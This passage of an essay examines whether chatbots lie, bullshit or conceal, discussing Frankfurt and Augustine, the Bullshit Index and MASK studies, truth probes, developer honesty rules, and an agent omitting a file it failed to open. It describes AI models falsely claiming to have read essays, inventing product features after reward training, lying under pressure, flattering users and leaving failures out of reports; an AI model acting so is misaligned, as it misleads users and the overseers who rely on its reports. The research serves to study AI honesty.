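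Hicks, Humphries and Slater wrote that systems like ChatGPT are not designed to represent the world. Their argument about the case in which ChatGPT does have intentions relies on this description, which now leaves out too much of the training. Developers today also score models on whether they solve mathematical problems and complete tasks correctly, so training favours answers that depend on the facts of the problem. This does not show that the models care about truth, but it makes it harder to infer from their design that they are indifferent to it.

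*The Polite Liar* (2025) describes how other writers took up the charge, including Sparrow and Flenady, who worry that universities that adopt AI writing tools will become indifferent to truth. It links Frankfurt's idea with Gunkel's view, which draws on Derrida, that language models generate meaning through differences between signs rather than through reference. The two ideas do not fit together well. A dealer who bullshits about a car's history is still talking about that car. If ChatGPT's words referred to nothing, its claim about Guinzburg's essays would be neither true nor false, and there would be no truth for it to be indifferent to. Calling a claim "bullshit" in Frankfurt's sense therefore assumes that it has meaning, just as calling it "false" does.

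### Measuring indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference to truth instead of inferring it from how models work. Their *Bullshit Index* compares what a model tells a user with what it seems to believe:

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a statement being true when it answers a multiple-choice question about it. The variable y is 1 if the model presents the statement to the user as true and 0 if it presents it as false, and r is the correlation between p and y over many statements. If the model's claims match its apparent beliefs, r is close to 1 and the index is close to 0. The index is also close to 0 if the model systematically states the opposite of what it believes, because r is then close to −1. An index close to 1 means the claims are almost uncorrelated with the beliefs.

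The researchers tested two small Llama models as shopping assistants, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The user wanted a certain feature, such as 5G support on a phone. The assistant's private information about the cheapest product confirmed the feature, ruled it out, or did not mention it. When the information ruled out the feature, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before the training and 67.9% after. When the information did not mention the feature, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training mainly made the models less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confusing them about it.

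An assistant with no information about a feature is in much the same position as ChatGPT was when it had not opened Guinzburg's essays. In both cases the system can give the answer the user would like, but has no information to support it. The experiment therefore gives some support to Stone and Stojnić's explanation that training on ratings encourages such answers.

The index separates bullshit from lying less neatly than Frankfurt did. Imagine a car dealer who knows which of his cars have been in a crash but tells every customer that the car has never been in one. His claims never vary with his beliefs, so by the reasoning behind the index he is completely indifferent to truth. Yet each time he sells a crashed car, he says something he believes to be false in order to be believed, which is a lie on the traditional definition. When Llama-3-8b claimed that a product had a feature that its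 information showed to be missing, it behaved more like this dealer than like the student who had not read the novel.

The researchers also counted cases of *paltering*, which means using true statements to mislead. One of their examples is an assistant that mentions an investment fund's strong past returns but not its high risks. After the training, paltering did nearly twice as much harm to users' choices as before. But another language model identified the paltering, and people who judged the same kinds of text barely agreed with one another, scoring from 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model did usually agree with the majority of the human judges.

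These figures are weak evidence of how often commercial chatbots mislead people in 2026, since the models were small and the training rewarded only satisfaction. The results also depend on treating a model's answer to a multiple-choice question as its belief. That answer is another output, so someone who doubts that chatbots have beliefs could say that the researchers found two outputs that no longer matched.

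### Griffiths on the gap between thought and speech

Griffiths wrote about lying two decades before he wrote about AI. In *Lying: An Augustinian Theology of Duplicity* (2004), he defends the view of Augustine, the early Christian theologian, that lying is always wrong. Like Augustine, he defines a lie as duplicitous speech, in which the speaker deliberately says something other than what she thinks. This definition does not require an intention to deceive, so under it the student in the dean's office has lied.

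His essay in The Lamp does not mention lying. People can say something other than what they think even when they speak without deliberation. A woman who greets a neighbour she cannot stand with "How lovely to see you!" does this, though she may be wondering whether she locked the car. So lying seems possible even if, as the essay holds, most speech has no accompanying thought for the words to contradict.

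The two works are compatible if "what she thinks" means her settled opinion rather than what is going through her mind. She dislikes the neighbour even while she is thinking about the car. Griffiths argues against thoughts that run alongside speech, and he does not have to deny that speakers have opinions. Augustine's own account of speech is harder to reconcile with Griffiths's essay. In *On the Trinity*, he says that the word that sounds outwardly is a sign of the word that shines inwardly. This is close to the jewel that Griffiths makes fun of, and Wittgenstein opens the *Investigations* by quoting a passage from Augustine and goes on to criticise its picture of language. Griffiths can keep Augustine's definition of lying without this theory, but he then needs another account of how a speaker can think one thing and say another.

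If ChatGPT has no opinions, it cannot lie, because there can be no gap between what it thinks and what it outputs. It also could not be truthful in Augustine's sense, because it would have no opinion for its words to match. This would distinguish human speech from machine output, even if both consist of words in intelligible order.

The definition also limits Griffiths's advice that the only way to find out what machine writing is like is to read it. Someone who checks Guinzburg's screenshots against her essays can discover that the quotations are invented, but reading the quotations won't show whether ChatGPT took them to be real. This hardly matters for a short story, because readers don't need to trust its author, but it matters a great deal for advice. People have good reason to ask where advice comes from before they rely on it.

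### The developers' rules

AI developers use "honest" in more than one way. Stone and Stojnić quote OpenAI researchers who wanted language models to be honest in the sense that "they shouldn't fabricate information or mislead the user". This standard concerns the output and its effect on the user. A well-made encyclopedia could meet it, so the standard does not assume that a chatbot believes anything.

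Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document describing how the company wants its models to behave, relies much more on belief. It says that Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true. A *sincere* assertion is a genuine first-person claim. A *performative* assertion is one that both sides know is not a direct expression of Claude's own views, such as a line in a persuasive essay the user requested. The rule allows performative assertions but forbids white lies. The constitution also forbids true statements that Claude selects to create a false impression.

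By this standard, praising an essay without opening it would be dishonest even if the essay were stunning, because Claude would have no opinion of it. A rule against false statements would not forbid this. Stone and Stojnić notice a similar gap in the way AI researchers usually check honesty, a method they trace to fact-checking in journalism. Fact-checkers set aside matters of opinion, so they would not check the word "stunning". Stone and Stojnić think an honest ChatGPT would not have used the word, because they doubt that its calculations amount to a judgement of taste.

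OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, is broader in one respect. Its 2025 versions tell models not to mislead users, either by making intentionally untrue statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding, and they call both lying. Most philosophers would call only the untrue statements lies, because their definitions require the liar to state something.

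The companies' words "believes", "intentionally" and "deliberately" could literally describe a model's mind. They could also set targets for training, with developers rewarding a model for giving users the same answer it gives when it has no incentive to give a different one. Rules used this way could make chatbots more reliable even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye were right that the output has no meaning. In that case, a chatbot that followed the rules would be honest only in the sense that its outputs were consistent in this way.

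Stone and Stojnić doubt that it would be enough for chatbots to be truthful. They think extravagant flattery would still be manipulative if it came from a system that really had read and admired the essays. ChatGPT also offered, unasked, to write Guinzburg's letter to the agent. An offer is neither true nor false, but Stone and Stojnić regard this one as a way of keeping her in the conversation, and compare it with other designs that encourage compulsive use of technology. It is hard to be sure of this from one conversation, since helpful people make unrequested offers too. Their general point is still right, because people can manipulate each other without saying anything false or insincere.

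### What a model says under pressure

The MASK benchmark, which Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in March 2025, tests for lying by comparing a model's statements in different settings. The researchers ask the model neutral questions to establish what it believes, then ask about the same matter in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else. In one example, the model has to work as a public relations assistant for the Fyre Festival, a failed music festival whose founder went to prison for fraud, and someone asks whether the festival scammed its customers. If the model denies this but says in answer to the neutral questions that the festival did scam them, the researchers count the denial as a lie. They do not count an evasive answer as a lie, and if the neutral answers are inconsistent, they do not treat the model as having a belief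 on the matter.

The benchmark has 1,500 such examples, 1,000 of them public. Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, many of which lied often under pressure. None was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate about the facts but not more honest. Developers have since replaced these models, so the scores are now mainly evidence that a model can be more accurate without being more honest.

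The method separates honest mistakes from lies, which a test of accuracy cannot do. A model that thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so under pressure has been honest. But the researchers assume that neutral questions reveal what a model believes. This is reasonable for people, who usually have less reason to hide their opinions when nothing is at stake. For a language model, a neutral question is just more text that affects what it produces next. A sceptic can say that the model continues a neutral conversation one way and a publicist's another, and that neither answer is its real opinion. The assumption would be more convincing if the neutral answer also guided what the model did, for instance if an agent that denied the fraud still refused to buy a ticket.

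One can also question whether a model playing a publicist is asserting anything sincerely. Under Anthropic's distinction between sincere and performative assertions, the model's denial is performative only if the person asking also knows that the model is not expressing its own view. If only the company that wrote the instructions knows this, the person asking has good reason to take the denial at face value. Human publicists who lie are likewise still lying when an employer has told them what to say.

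Guinzburg's conversation would be hard to score by this method. A researcher would have to ask ChatGPT, in a neutral setting with the same links, whether it had opened them. If it said no, its claim to have read every word would count as a lie. If it gave the same false answer, the method would treat it as mistaken about itself. Since she asked almost exactly this question and got a false answer, the result might depend on whether her question was neutral. She sounded suspicious, and ChatGPT had already given her a lot of praise that depended on its having opened the links.

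### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Other researchers have tried to avoid relying on models' output. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a *probe*, a small program that predicts whether a statement is true from a language model's internal activity as the model processes it. The probe was right in roughly 71–83% of cases, depending on the model. If such a probe detected belief, anyone could compare a model's beliefs with its output and find the mismatch that Augustine described.

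Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that the probes had probably found something else. They tested the probes on negated statements, such as "Madrid is not the capital of Spain", which anyone who believes that Madrid is the capital must reject. Probes that did well on ordinary statements often failed on these. The probes may have been responding to features that usually accompany true statements in a particular set of examples.

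Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to build negation into the search. They looked for a value p inside the model that behaved like a probability, so that for any statement x:

p(x) + p(not x) ≈ 1

They also required the value to be clearly above or below one half, since giving every statement a probability of one half would meet the previous condition. Their method did not need statements labelled as true or false. But Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that negating a statement reverses other things besides its truth. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to the text, the method often picked out what Alice thought instead of what was true.

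In ordinary use, a probe meant to find a model's beliefs could instead find what most people on the internet would say. That usually matches the truth, but a model can represent a common opinion without sharing it, just as a historian can represent the opinions of medieval doctors. To count as a belief, an internal state would at least have to influence what the model does. Marks and Tegmark's interventions on LLaMA models met part of this requirement, since changing the internal pattern changed which statements the models treated as true. Anscombe and Wittgenstein would require more, since for them even a reliable inner state counts as a belief only through its place in what someone says and does over time.

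Most of these studies also used statements about geography, companies and other general facts. Whether ChatGPT lied to Guinzburg depends on whether it had any view about what it had just done. A probe that worked perfectly on capital cities might be no help in determining that.

### Leaving things out

An AI agent can also mislead people by what it leaves out. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise five reports, and it cannot open one of them. If it sends a good summary of the other four without mentioning the problem, the user may not find out that one is missing.

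If the summary states that it covers all five reports, it is false. The harder case is a summary in which every sentence is true. By Griffiths's definition of writing, the model has put words in intelligible order, and there is nothing more to assess, since the missing sentence is not part of what it wrote. His definition of lying does not cover the omission either. Augustine held that hiding the truth by keeping silent is not lying, because a liar must put forward something false.

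On the intention view, whether the model was dishonest depends on whether it meant to leave the user with a false belief. This intention would not be speaker meaning in Grice's sense, because someone who means something wants the hearer to recognise the intention, while someone who conceals a missing file hopes that nobody will. One could therefore hold that chatbots mean nothing by their words but still conceal things, provided that chatbots have simpler intentions about what users will believe. Even Stone and Stojnić, who need no intentions to explain what the summary means, would need some to explain why failing to mention the missing file was dishonest and not just unhelpful.

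Followers of Wittgenstein can compare an AI agent that fails to open a file and doesn't mention it with a guest who tactfully says nothing about a burnt dinner. The agent has at least encountered the problem, just as the guest has noticed the dinner. Whether the agent was keeping quiet about the file depends on what else it did. If it spent the next hour working around the failure and then wrote a report that avoided the subject, "keeping quiet" would be a natural description.

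On the commitment account, anyone who reports on finished work is obliged to mention what went wrong. A builder who reports that the wall is up, but not that he cracked a pipe behind it, has failed the customer whether he hid the crack or forgot about it, though only hiding it would be dishonest. A model that leaves out a problem can therefore fail in the same way even if it has no intentions. People who deny that anyone can hold a model to its word would have to say that the failure was its developer's.

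OpenAI's rule also depends on why a model omits information, since it covers what the model withholds *deliberately*. Telling the agent to report every obstacle would not reveal why it had left some out, even if it then reported them all. People also mention more when asked, whether they had been concealing something or had thought it unimportant. Researchers could learn more by varying whether reporting a problem would lower the model's score. If the model left out missing files mainly when mentioning them would lower its score, and reported equally minor problems that did not affect the score, the omissions would look like concealment. If it left out both at the same rate, carelessness would be the better explanation.
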